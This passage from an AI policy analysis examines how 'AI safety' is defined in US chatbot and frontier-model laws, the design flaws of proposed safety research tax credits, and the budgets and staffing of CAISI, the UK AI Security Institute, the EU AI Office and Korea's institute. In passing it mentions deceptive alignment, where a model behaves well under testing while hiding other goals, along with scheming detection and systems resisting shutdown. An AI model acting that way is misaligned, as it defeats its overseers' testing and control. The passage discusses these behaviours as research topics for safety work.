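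CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which covers an earlier round of the project with just over 950 documents, ranked "governance failure" as the most covered risk and lack of transparency among the top three. In the later results, based on about 1,000 documents, security vulnerabilities ranked first and transparency fell to fifth. So few added documents could hardly have caused that change alone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the model had misapplied the governance failure category, so someone comparing the two rankings could easily mistake a change in coding for a change in policy.

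AGORA's growth can mislead in the same way. It held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024, according to *Introducing AGORA*. Some of the documents added later were older laws that its staff had not yet collected.

### "Safety" in chatbot laws

California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users that the chatbot is not human and to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. According to Axios's *Three state AI laws we're watching* (2025), the bill's sponsor wanted to protect people from the "addictive, isolating, and influential aspects" of chatbots and to let families sue. The bill's official heading was "Companion chatbots". A follow-up bill, SB 1119, would add measures such as checking users' ages. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as introduced in June, with the heading "Companion chatbots: children's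 safety".

Titles are therefore a poor guide to subject. A title search for "safety" would find Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, two frontier-model laws in Steptoe's August edition. It would also find Colorado's 2026 chatbot law, which Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* says is now called the Chatbot Safety Act. But it would miss SB 243 and SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act).

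Journalists use the term just as flexibly. *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (Axios, 2026) applies "AI safety" to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged violence or suicide. In one, a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. This case involves both meanings of safety, because a chatbot that encourages a delusional person to attack a crowd could harm both that person and the public.

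Most chatbot laws do not concern mass casualties, and legislators put them in separate statutes from laws on catastrophic risk. SB 243, for example, did not change what counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The scope of chatbot regulation may be widening. According to Giella (2026) in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, a New Jersey bill, A5607, would cover customer service and general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, and providers could be liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

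### Exemptions that counts leave out

Companies have reason to narrow chatbot duties, as they do with frontier-model duties. In September 2026, McQue's NPR investigation *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* reported that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

Small differences in wording can change which children a bill covers. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares similar bills in several states. Arizona's bill applied its disclosure requirements for children only to "an account holder who is a minor", so it would not cover a 12-year-old who used a chatbot without registering. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Some safety advocates consider these provisions loopholes. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to them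 for different reasons, so not everyone in the industry wanted this wording.

Some exemptions are easy to defend. Under Colorado's HB 26-1263, which became the Chatbot Safety Act, an app store or search engine is not a chatbot's operator "solely because" it provides access to one. An app store should not have to redesign every chatbot it carries. Google would still be an operator of its own chatbot under this wording, because it makes the chatbot available to the public.

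A tracker would count a strict chatbot law and one full of exemptions as one law each. If companies win more exemptions as more states pass laws, the number of chatbot safety laws could rise while the average law protects fewer children.

### Seventeen subjects in one bill

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which has 17 titles, or main parts. One title would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Another would repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Others cover children's online safety, minors' use of AI companions, bias audits, copyright and the effect of data centers on electricity bills. The draft would also write CAISI into law and create a program to evaluate advanced AI.

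The draft bundles separate subjects into one bill, which is different from widening a definition. Its general definitions cover only four terms, and "safety" isn't one of them. Many titles have their own definitions. For example, the draft generally defines a "covered entity" by thresholds such as revenue or the number of people whose data it processes, but the title on job losses instead defines it mainly by whether a company is publicly traded. Adding the repeal of Section 230 does not change which systems the evaluation program would test. In the table of contents, the word "safety" appears in headings about children and legal liability, but not in the evaluation program's headings.

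Bundling can still affect catastrophic-risk work by changing how senators vote. Senators who want the evaluation program but oppose repealing Section 230 would have to accept or reject both, unless they could amend the bill. The child-protection titles might equally attract votes that a bill about advanced AI alone would not get.

Counts are also unreliable because they depend on whether a tracker counts whole bills or individual titles. If a coder decides that only the evaluation program in Blackburn's draft concerns catastrophic risk, the draft counts as one bill on the subject, but only one of its 17 titles, or about 6 percent, does.

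### A new name for all AI

President Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" could distort counts, although it did not change the scope of any law. A tracker that searches only for "artificial intelligence" could now miss new agency documents and report a decline in federal activity. A search for "super intelligence" could return both an agency's rules for buying office software and the ban on superintelligent AI proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. Trackers can avoid both errors by searching for every name and classifying documents by what they cover.

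### How to tell widening from a shared word

Suppose ten laws used the word "safety" in 2024, five about catastrophic risk and five about children. By 2026 there are forty, with the same five about catastrophic risk and the other 35 about children and chatbots. The catastrophic-risk share has fallen from 50 to 12.5 percent, although those five laws haven't changed. A chart of the shares would seem to show the meaning of "safety" widening, when legislators had only used a popular word for another subject.

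A better comparison would work as follows.

1. Collect every AI law that Congress and the states enacted from 2019 through 2026, using one rule for what to include, and divide the laws into provisions so that bundles do not distort the totals.
2. Record whether each provision uses the word "safety", whether the law defines it, and which earlier text the provision amends or copies.
3. Hide the titles, dates and the word "safety" from the coders, and have them record which harms each provision covers and whether it creates a benefit or a duty.
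4. Whenever the categories change, code a sample of older laws under both the old and the new categories.

The results would differ depending on what had happened.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The legal meaning of safety widened | Provisions that already used the word cover more harms after later amendments or renewals |
| Separate subjects share a word | New laws use the word for other harms, while older provisions keep their scope |
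| Coders changed their categories | The same older laws receive different codes under the new categories |

More than one of these could be true, and the comparison would show how much each contributed. Researchers should hide the word "safety" from coders, who may otherwise assume that a chatbot law and a frontier-model law address the same problem. Language models could code thousands of provisions cheaply, but researchers would need to compare their coding with that of people on several hundred provisions, including many on rare subjects such as loss of control.

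Researchers could also use topic modeling, which groups documents by the words they tend to share. The ACLU (2026) used it to find themes in state AI bills, such as generative AI and task forces. Topic modeling does not depend on categories chosen in advance, but it could group laws together just because they share the word "safety". It therefore works better as a check on human coding than as a replacement.

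Nobody appears to have made this comparison. The available evidence on duty provisions is more consistent with different kinds of law sharing the term "AI safety" than with the term's meaning widening. Chatbot laws multiplied, but the definition of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois still did not include chatbot harms. The state counts provide much less evidence about benefit provisions. Hayden found 43 budget laws that mention AI, but sorted them by broad purposes such as education and economic development and did not record how much money, if any, went to preventing harm.

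## Calculations of what an AI safety tax credit would pay for

Congress could support AI safety research by letting companies subtract part of what they spend on it from their tax bills. The definition of safety research would help determine how much each company received. Two American proposals are detailed enough to analyze, one from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other from law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel.

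### Eight kinds of qualifying research

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from March 2025, proposes a credit worth 25 percent of a developer's qualifying spending. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a publicly available policy on managing its models' risks. The credit would expire after ten years.

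In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, Haykel calls its approach to qualifying research "expansive". The table lists the eight areas, with invented examples of work that might qualify.

| Area | Possible catastrophic-risk work | Possible product work |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Stopping spies from copying a model's weights | Protecting customers' accounts |
| Alignment | Detecting a model that deceives its testers | Making a chatbot more polite |
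| Transparency | Finding hidden goals inside a model | Explaining a loan decision |
| Governance | Deciding which tests a model must pass before release | Writing a policy on employees' use of AI |
| Privacy | Letting outsiders test a model without seeing its weights | Removing customers' names from data |
| Safety | Shutting down a system that resists control | Making a customer service bot crash less often |
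| Fairness | None that is obvious | Improving a model's Spanish |
| Human-AI collaboration | Helping people supervise systems that work faster than they do | Redesigning a coding assistant |

Deleting a few areas would do little to focus this credit on catastrophic risk. Alignment, for instance, covers any approach to "ensuring AI systems align with human values", which could include a lot of ordinary chatbot training.

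The group's wording changed between the memo and Haykel's explanation. "Bias and Fairness", which meant finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes, became "Fairness", which means ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. The new definition could also cover a model that works badly in Spanish, but it may no longer cover hiring software that rejects older applicants, because the applicants aren't its users. The group was seeking Republican support, which may explain why it dropped "bias".

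### A credit modeled on orphan drugs

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) estimates that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. It proposes a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and public safety projects paid for by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

The main precedent for these calculations is the orphan drug credit. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed which projects they spent it on. He thinks a safety credit could do the same for AI developers. As an example of resources not going to safety, he notes that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 or 2 percent.

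It is harder for an outsider to check whether an experiment makes AI safer than whether a drug trial concerns a disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, says Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recognize this difference. They would start with "broad but verifiable" categories of spending, such as alignment, interpretability, testing against attacks, and training workers in secure design, and refine them later.

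Refining the categories could be difficult because companies that qualify at the start will resist losing the money. Congress did narrow the research credit five years after creating it, but the credit had expired by then.

The draft also proposed tax surcharges on developers whose systems posed preventable risks. The published article's abstract mentions only the recapture of earlier tax benefits, a much weaker penalty. A company that had claimed $10 million a year for five years could lose $50 million, but a reckless company that had never claimed a benefit would have nothing to return.

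### AI tax bills in Congress

Neither proposal appears to have become a bill. Axios reported in March 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget package. The law Congress passed in July had no such credit, but it let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, which helps capability research as much as safety research. Arbel was still presenting the safety credit as a proposal in April 2026.

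Members of Congress have introduced AI tax bills for purposes other than safety. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) would create a credit for employers who train workers to use AI. According to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, the credit would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee. Another House bill includes a 50 percent credit for cybersecurity training. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes a bill that would instead tax AI developers and spend the money on creating jobs.

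Every congressional district has employers who train workers, but few have a frontier AI developer. The popularity of training credits therefore fits models of distributive politics, though legislators' worries about unemployment explain it at least as well.

### Confusing a credit with an exemption

Haykel illustrates the proposal with a fictional developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He takes 25 percent of the $40 million, which is $10 million, and calls the result the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. But a credit reduces the tax itself, while an exemption only reduces taxable income. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a $10 million exemption would save Matrix $2.1 million, whereas a $10 million credit would save it the full $10 million.

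| Treatment of the $10 million | Taxable income | Tax | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax break | $1 billion | $210 million | None |
| Exemption | $990 million | $207.9 million | $2.1 million |
| Credit | $1 billion | $200 million | $10 million |

The credit would pay for 25 percent of Matrix's research, while the exemption would pay for about 5 percent. The memo clearly proposes a credit, so the reference to an exemption in the explanation is probably a mistake. But if a drafter copied the explanation into a bill, companies would receive about a fifth of the intended support.

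A developer that is losing money owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit would not help it until it became profitable. Haykel suggests that Congress could make the credit refundable, so that the Treasury would pay the developer in cash, or transferable, so that the developer could sell it to another company. If Matrix had no taxable profit, it would get $10 million from a refundable credit, or $9 million from selling a transferable one at 90 cents on the dollar. A refundable credit works much like a grant, except that no agency chooses which projects to fund.

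### Earning the credit while alignment work falls

A hypothetical company spends $20 million on alignment and $20 million on privacy one year, then $15 million on alignment and $30 million on privacy the next. Its total rises from $40 million to $45 million, so it passes the test of exceeding last year's spending. If the credit covers all qualifying spending, as in the Matrix example, the company receives $11.25 million even though it cut its alignment spending by a quarter.

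Other rules would produce very different payments.

| What the 25 percent credit covers | Eligible amount | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| All spending, if the total rose | $45 million | $11.25 million |
| Only the increase in the total | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| All spending in each area that grew | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Only the increase in each area that grew | $10 million | $2.5 million |
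| Only the increase in the total, if no area shrank | None | None |

Paying only for the increase in the total saves the Treasury $10 million, but the company still gets money for expanding privacy research while cutting alignment research.

A separate baseline for each area can make this worse. The company gets $2.5 million, twice as much as under a single baseline, because the credit counts the growth in privacy spending but not the fall in alignment spending. If the company then spent $25 million on alignment and $20 million on privacy in the third year, its total spending would be the same as the year before, but it would earn another $2.5 million for the growth in alignment spending.

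Denying the credit whenever spending on any research area falls would prevent this, unless the company relabeled some of its work. If it described $6 million of its second-year privacy research as alignment, it would report $21 million on alignment and $24 million on privacy, both more than in the first year, and would qualify again.

The credit makes both alignment and privacy research 25 percent cheaper, so it gives the company no reason to favor either. The company may have moved money from alignment to privacy because its customers asked for privacy. A narrower credit would give it a reason to prefer alignment.

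### The problem with a one-year baseline

The requirement to exceed last year's spending creates a sharp cutoff. A company that spent $40 million last year gets no credit if it spends $40 million again, but a credit of about $10 million if it spends one dollar more.

A company could also exploit the rule by moving projects between years. If it planned to spend $40 million every year but instead alternated between $30 million and $50 million, it would qualify every second year and collect $12.5 million each time, without doing more research overall. If the credit applied only to the increase in spending, the company would still collect $5 million every second year.

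The existing research credit handles this better. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* describes a simplified method that gives a company a credit of 14 percent of its spending above half its average for the previous three years. If the company spends a steady $40 million a year, its credit is 14 percent of $20 million, or $2.8 million a year. If it has long alternated between $30 million and $50 million, it gets about $1.2 million in the low years and $4.4 million in the high ones. Either way, it gets $5.6 million every two years.

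Safety researchers' work can often qualify for the existing research credit, but capability research qualifies on the same terms, so the credit doesn't favor safety. A new safety credit would need a rule on whether companies could claim both credits for the same expense. If they had to choose, a company with steady spending would gain about 18 percentage points from the safety credit, because it already gets 7 percent from the research credit.

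### How much new research a credit would buy

Suppose Matrix would spend $40 million on safety research without the credit and $44 million with it. The Treasury then gives up $11 million to get $4 million of new research. If half of the new research concerns catastrophic risk, each added dollar of catastrophic-risk research costs the public $5.50.

A 25 percent credit on all spending adds as much research spending as it costs the Treasury only if the company increases its spending by a third. Matrix would have to raise its spending from $40 million to about $53.3 million, and the credit would cost the Treasury $13.3 million. If companies increase their spending by less than a third, a grant of the same size as the credit could buy more new research, provided the recipient did not cut its own spending in response.

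The case for a credit is stronger if outside researchers cannot do the same work. Haykel argues that leading developers have the most access to advanced systems and the money and expertise to study them. A university with a $13.3 million grant might be unable to test an unreleased model, however much it offered to pay.

The credit may also be small compared with what a company gives up by doing safety research. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $100 million a year to run and could earn $300 million serving customers. A $25 million credit would rarely persuade the company to use the whole cluster for safety research. It could still influence smaller decisions, such as which project gets the next few engineers, and Arbel mainly has these in mind.

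A credit that pays for work a company would have done anyway frees money for other uses, including capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) presents a model in which subsidies to AI developers can make AI less safe. In the model, subsidizing a developer often improves safety if that developer is much more safety-conscious, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more so. A credit for safety research is more targeted than a general subsidy, so this result applies mainly to the part of the credit that buys no new safety work.

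### Relabeling capability research

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to his proposal is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. He replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, and that it would be "economically irrational" for them to use elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, especially since they could damage their reputations. The article also proposes that companies attest to their safety spending and undergo audits.

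This reply deals with diversion better than with relabeling. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training its models to follow instructions more accurately. The work makes the product more useful, and it may also make the model more likely to obey safety instructions. If the developer reports a tenth of that spending as alignment research, perhaps sincerely, it receives a $25 million credit without changing any experiment.

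Much of what AI companies publish as safety research also improves their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found that 39 percent of relevant papers from leading companies were about better ways to train models on human feedback, which also tends to make chatbots more useful. Another 24 percent were about understanding how models work internally. These are shares of papers from 2024 or earlier, not of spending, but they show that companies funded such research without a special credit.

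*Safetywashing* (2024) warns that people often assume anything a safety team publishes is safety research. Companies can also present general improvements as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise with capability. The paper recommends that researchers report how closely each safety measure tracks capability.

An auditor could use this advice to reject a project that raised a safety score only as much as a generally better model would have. But this test would also exclude some valuable work that improves both safety and capability, as well as failed experiments that raise no score but could show other researchers which methods to avoid.

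The 2025 draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* suggested that the Internal Revenue Service could rely on its experience with research claims, detailed company records and industry benchmarks. Records can prove that a company paid certain researchers to run certain experiments, but they are less helpful for deciding whether those experiments were mainly about safety. Benchmarks that track capability would not settle that question either.

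### Drafting safeguards and their costs

A closed list would limit relabeling if its categories were narrow. For example, Congress could write that safety research *means*, rather than *includes*, work on preventing loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. Most privacy research would then earn no credit. But the list would also exclude privacy methods that help outsiders test dangerous models, and it could soon go out of date. A list written in 2016 would predate ChatGPT by six years. Congress could let the Treasury update the list, but companies would lobby the Treasury, which dropped a strict rule for the research credit in 2003 after companies objected.

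Separate baselines help only if Congress also decides what happens when spending in one area falls. They require companies to divide shared costs, such as the salary of someone who works on both alignment and transparency. A company might also lose the credit by making a sensible decision, such as moving staff to security after finishing a large alignment project.

A cap on the credit's total cost would limit the Treasury's losses but make companies compete for the money. If Congress allowed $100 million and companies claimed $200 million, each company could receive half of its claim, which would turn a 25 percent credit into a 12.5 percent one. Claims for privacy work would then reduce the money available for alignment work. If Congress instead capped the credit at $5 million per company, a company would reach the limit after $20 million of spending, so a developer already spending $40 million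 would have no tax incentive to spend more.

Congress could also require a technical agency or outside body to certify projects before companies claim the credit. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) would similarly let AI data centers claim bonus depreciation, which speeds up tax deductions for equipment, only if they earned a gold or platinum rating under LEED, a green building standard. A LEED assessor can measure a building's energy and water use, but there is no equally settled way to measure alignment research. CAISI might have the expertise to judge this research, but its proposed budget is already small for its duties, and companies might wait months for a decision.

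Arbel would also tie customers' tax breaks to certification. He suggests a credit of perhaps 10 percent on certified AI services, so a business that spent $1 million on them would get $100,000 back. Certifiers would look for properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training or testing while concealing other goals. Because the credit rewards safer products rather than research spending, companies would gain less by relabeling other research as safety research. But a deceptive model might pass certification by behaving well during the test, and most of the credit would go to ordinary uses of AI.

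Publication is easier to enforce. Haykel argues that it would let outsiders judge whether a credit was producing meaningful research, and other developers could use the results. The group's proposal allows companies to redact sensitive findings, which is necessary for work on weapons or on protecting model weights, but a company could also use redactions to hide weak research. If the publication rule were strict, companies might prefer projects that would make good papers over equally valuable work they could not safely describe. They might also hesitate to give rivals a technique they had paid to develop.

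The ten-year expiry date would force Congress to review the credit. Ten years is a long time to keep a poor definition of AI safety, but a much shorter period could discourage companies from starting long projects. Renewal would also reopen the definition to lobbying. Past renewals have narrowed some programs and widened others, so an expiry date does not reliably keep a program focused.

### Prizes and minimum shares

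Prizes would avoid paying companies for research they had merely relabeled, because a company would have to solve a problem to be paid. The AI Grand Challenges Act, a 2026 Senate bill, would have the National Science Foundation award prizes of at least $1 million for solving defined problems. American Action Forum lists AI safety and transparency among the possible subjects. Officials would first need to choose a problem whose solution they could recognize. They could more easily recognize a working method of detecting stolen model weights than proof that a model has no hidden goals.

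Governments could also require developers to do a minimum amount of safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses an AI Futures Project proposal to set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers. A developer with 100,000 chips and a 10 percent safety minimum would have to use 10,000 of them for safety research, regardless of how much it saved in tax. The paper notes, however, that if much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, extra chips add relatively little, and slowing capability research gives that progress more time.

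Like a credit, a minimum share would need a definition of safety research, and companies would again have reason to want a broad one. If making chatbots more polite counted as alignment, a developer might meet the 10 percent requirement without doing any new research. A broader definition would make this duty easier to satisfy, although companies usually gain when legislators narrow a duty.

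## Budget and survey evidence on whether broad definitions draw resources away

Suppose an institute's spending on catastrophic-risk work falls from $8 million to $6 million in the year legislators widen its definition of AI safety. The fall could have been caused by the wider definition, a new director with other interests, or a budget cut that would have happened anyway. If the program would have lost supporters under the narrower definition and ended up with $5 million, the wider definition left more money for catastrophic-risk work.

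The diversion claim holds that a narrower legal definition would have led to more money, staff or attention for catastrophic-risk work. Nobody can observe that alternative directly. If B is the budget and s is the share spent on the original purpose, the claim is that sB would have been larger under the narrower definition. A rival claim is that a broad definition attracts enough support to increase sB, even though s falls. Definitions may also hardly matter, because the people who run a program and the committees that fund it decide both s and B.

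### CAISI's budget

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026. They called for "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and "up to" $10 million of work through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have spent less on CAISI and still followed the instructions. Changing "up to" to "no less than" would probably protect CAISI's work better than a narrower definition.

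For fiscal 2027, NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million over its existing base of $11 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the figure as $28 million. Judging by the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), they seem to have credited CAISI with the full $17 million increase proposed for NIST's AI budget, nearly $1 million of which is a routine adjustment.

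H.R. 9363, the House bill that would give CAISI a statutory mandate, would authorize $20 million a year, which is less than either figure. Roll Call reports that this limit would apply through 2032. Unless legislators raise it, the bill would authorize less than the administration has already requested.

NIST would spend $11 million of the $16 million increase on rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, covering their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, and for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". In its request, NIST cites cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as reasons for the increase, but doesn't specify how much would go to each. One round of tests might measure both how well a Chinese model writes software and whether it can help someone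 make a pathogen.

The request also lists 34 new posts. Two are for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, but most have general titles, such as AI research scientist, and none mentions biology or chemistry. Working out how much of CAISI's staff time goes to catastrophic risk would require its work plans or timesheets.

CAISI competes for money with the rest of NIST's budget. In fiscal 2026 Congress put $663 million of earmarks into that budget, more than a third of the total and about 66 times CAISI's allocation. We would expect this if legislators work hardest for projects they can claim credit for at home. The administration proposed removing the earmarks, but the House's version of the 2027 budget included $275 million of them. Narrowing the definition of AI safety would not have moved any of this money to CAISI.

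NIST requested a program increase only for AI. It proposed cutting quantum research by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million. No statute defined CAISI's work at the time, so the proposed increase came from the administration's priorities, not a legal definition.

### Who runs CAISI

CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since been acting director. The administration has also renamed the center again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

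In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the center. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

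In June 2026, the White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, which shows how much leaders can change without changing a legal definition. NIST had forecast in its budget request that April that CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. If the order stays in force, CAISI will publish none, however much Congress appropriates, though it may continue testing in secret.

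### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year (about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates), roughly nine times CAISI's allocation, and has more than 100 technical staff. Both governments told their institutes in 2025 to concentrate on risks with security implications, so different mandates don't explain the gap well. The countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison shows that institutes with similar purposes can have very different budgets.

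Britain's change to its AI institute's name and mandate in February 2025 does not clearly test the diversion claim, although ministers explicitly removed subjects, including bias, from the institute's work. If bias had been taking resources from work on weapons and loss of control, removing it should have freed some. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department would handle bias through programs such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This describes a division of labor but doesn't show whether any money moved. A ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) presents the institute's security priorities as ones it had always had. If so, there was little bias work to remove and little money to free.

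The institute lists seven areas of research. Five (cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy) are mostly about dangerous misuse or loss of control. The other two, human influence and societal resilience, are broader. The institute doesn't publish a budget for each area. Neither its list nor the annual report of DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department at the time, shows how the balance changed after February 2025. DSIT does report that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

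In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread evenly over four years, for example, that would raise the institute's annual budget by about 45 percent. The government also promised £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biosecurity. The newspaper describes growing pressure on governments as a result of security incidents during testing of models developed by OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents seem a more likely cause of the funding increase than the change ministers had made to the definition 20 months earlier.

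### The EU AI Office and Korea's institute

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include large-scale discrimination, but the EU's work under the Act is fairly narrow. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes one of the AI Office's units as focusing on how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 staff in total, and the European Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027.

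The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom more than 40, or a little under 30 percent, work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission also lists units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good", which mostly promote AI. These units draw staff away from safety only if the Commission would have given a safety-only office more people than the safety unit has now.

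Difficulty hiring has also limited the office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff but still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. A narrower definition would not have filled either post. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

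South Korea would be a useful test because its law defines AI safety very broadly. Its institute opened in 2024 with eight staff and planned to have 18 by the following January and eventually about 30 (Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*). In October 2025 the institute's director expected sharply higher funding in 2026, which he planned to use partly to expand testing (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). A budget that grew after a broad definition would fit the rival claim, but other governments were also spending more on AI safety, so Korea might have increased its funding anyway.

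The director also told Yoo that institutes around the world were moving from theoretical threats from AI models toward security risks such as malicious use. The institutes' legal mandates differ widely, so the trend probably has shared causes, such as new capabilities or American policy. The shift could also mean less work on loss of control, even where the total for catastrophic risk does not fall.

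| Institute | Money and staff | Split by type of work |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million and 34 more posts requested for 2027 | Of the requested increase, $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised; over 100 technical staff | Seven research areas, without amounts |
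| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff; about 40 more posts expected in 2027 | Over 40 staff in the AI safety unit |
| Korea's institute | 8 staff at its launch, about 30 planned | Sections for policy, evaluation and research, without amounts |

### What grant programs ask for and what they fund

Grant programs offer better evidence than whole institutes because funders publish both their calls for proposals and the winners. If a broad call draws money away from catastrophic-risk work, the shift should be visible among the winning projects.

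The UK AI Security Institute's call, *The Alignment Project*, had a narrow purpose but was open to people from any field. It sought ways to reduce risks from misaligned systems, meaning AI that does not act as its developers intend. The two priority questions were how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. This left little room for work on unfair loan decisions.

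The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and put total funding at £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. Judging by the wording of the funding call, most of this money probably went to research on loss of control.

This narrow program began with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists further support, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. So a program doesn't always need a broad definition to attract supporters, at least when they include wealthy companies with an interest in the subject. Nobody knows how much a broader call would have raised.

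The AI Security Institute's grants have also changed direction while its mandate stayed the same. In March 2025, just after the renaming, the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on topics such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The much larger Alignment Project followed that summer. The institute then said a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Its managers could therefore expand alignment grants and then scale them back without a change in any definition.

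The 2023 call for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, was horizontally broader than the Alignment Project. NSF wanted methods for making systems that learn from data safe with high confidence, and such systems include self-driving cars as well as frontier models. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, helped pay for the $20 million program. The first 11 grants included work on testing self-driving cars. One can't call this diversion without knowing whether NSF would otherwise have spent its share on a narrower program.

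Changes in NSF's total budget could easily affect safety funding more than the wording of any call for proposals. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $4.0 billion for the agency, $4.8 billion less than Congress enacted for 2026. If NSF cut every program in proportion, a $10 million safety program would shrink to about $4.5 million. The program would then have to more than double the share it spends on catastrophic-risk work to keep that spending the same.

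A private fund shows another way to limit competition between subjects. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes 11 grantees sharing more than $5 million. The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One grant was for detecting "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and another was for detecting biological threats. If a funder sets a budget for each subject in advance, good proposals on labeling fake images can't take money from biosecurity.

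### Who pays to enforce the state laws

A duty on AI developers has little effect if no one has time to enforce it. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way but fund oversight differently.

New York created an office that large developers fund, so its budget should be fairly safe from competition with schools or roads. Illinois requires developers to hire independent auditors, so the companies bear much of the cost of checking compliance. California gave the work to existing offices. Its emergency services office receives incident reports and its attorney general can seek penalties, but unless legislators provide extra money, both must do this alongside their other work.

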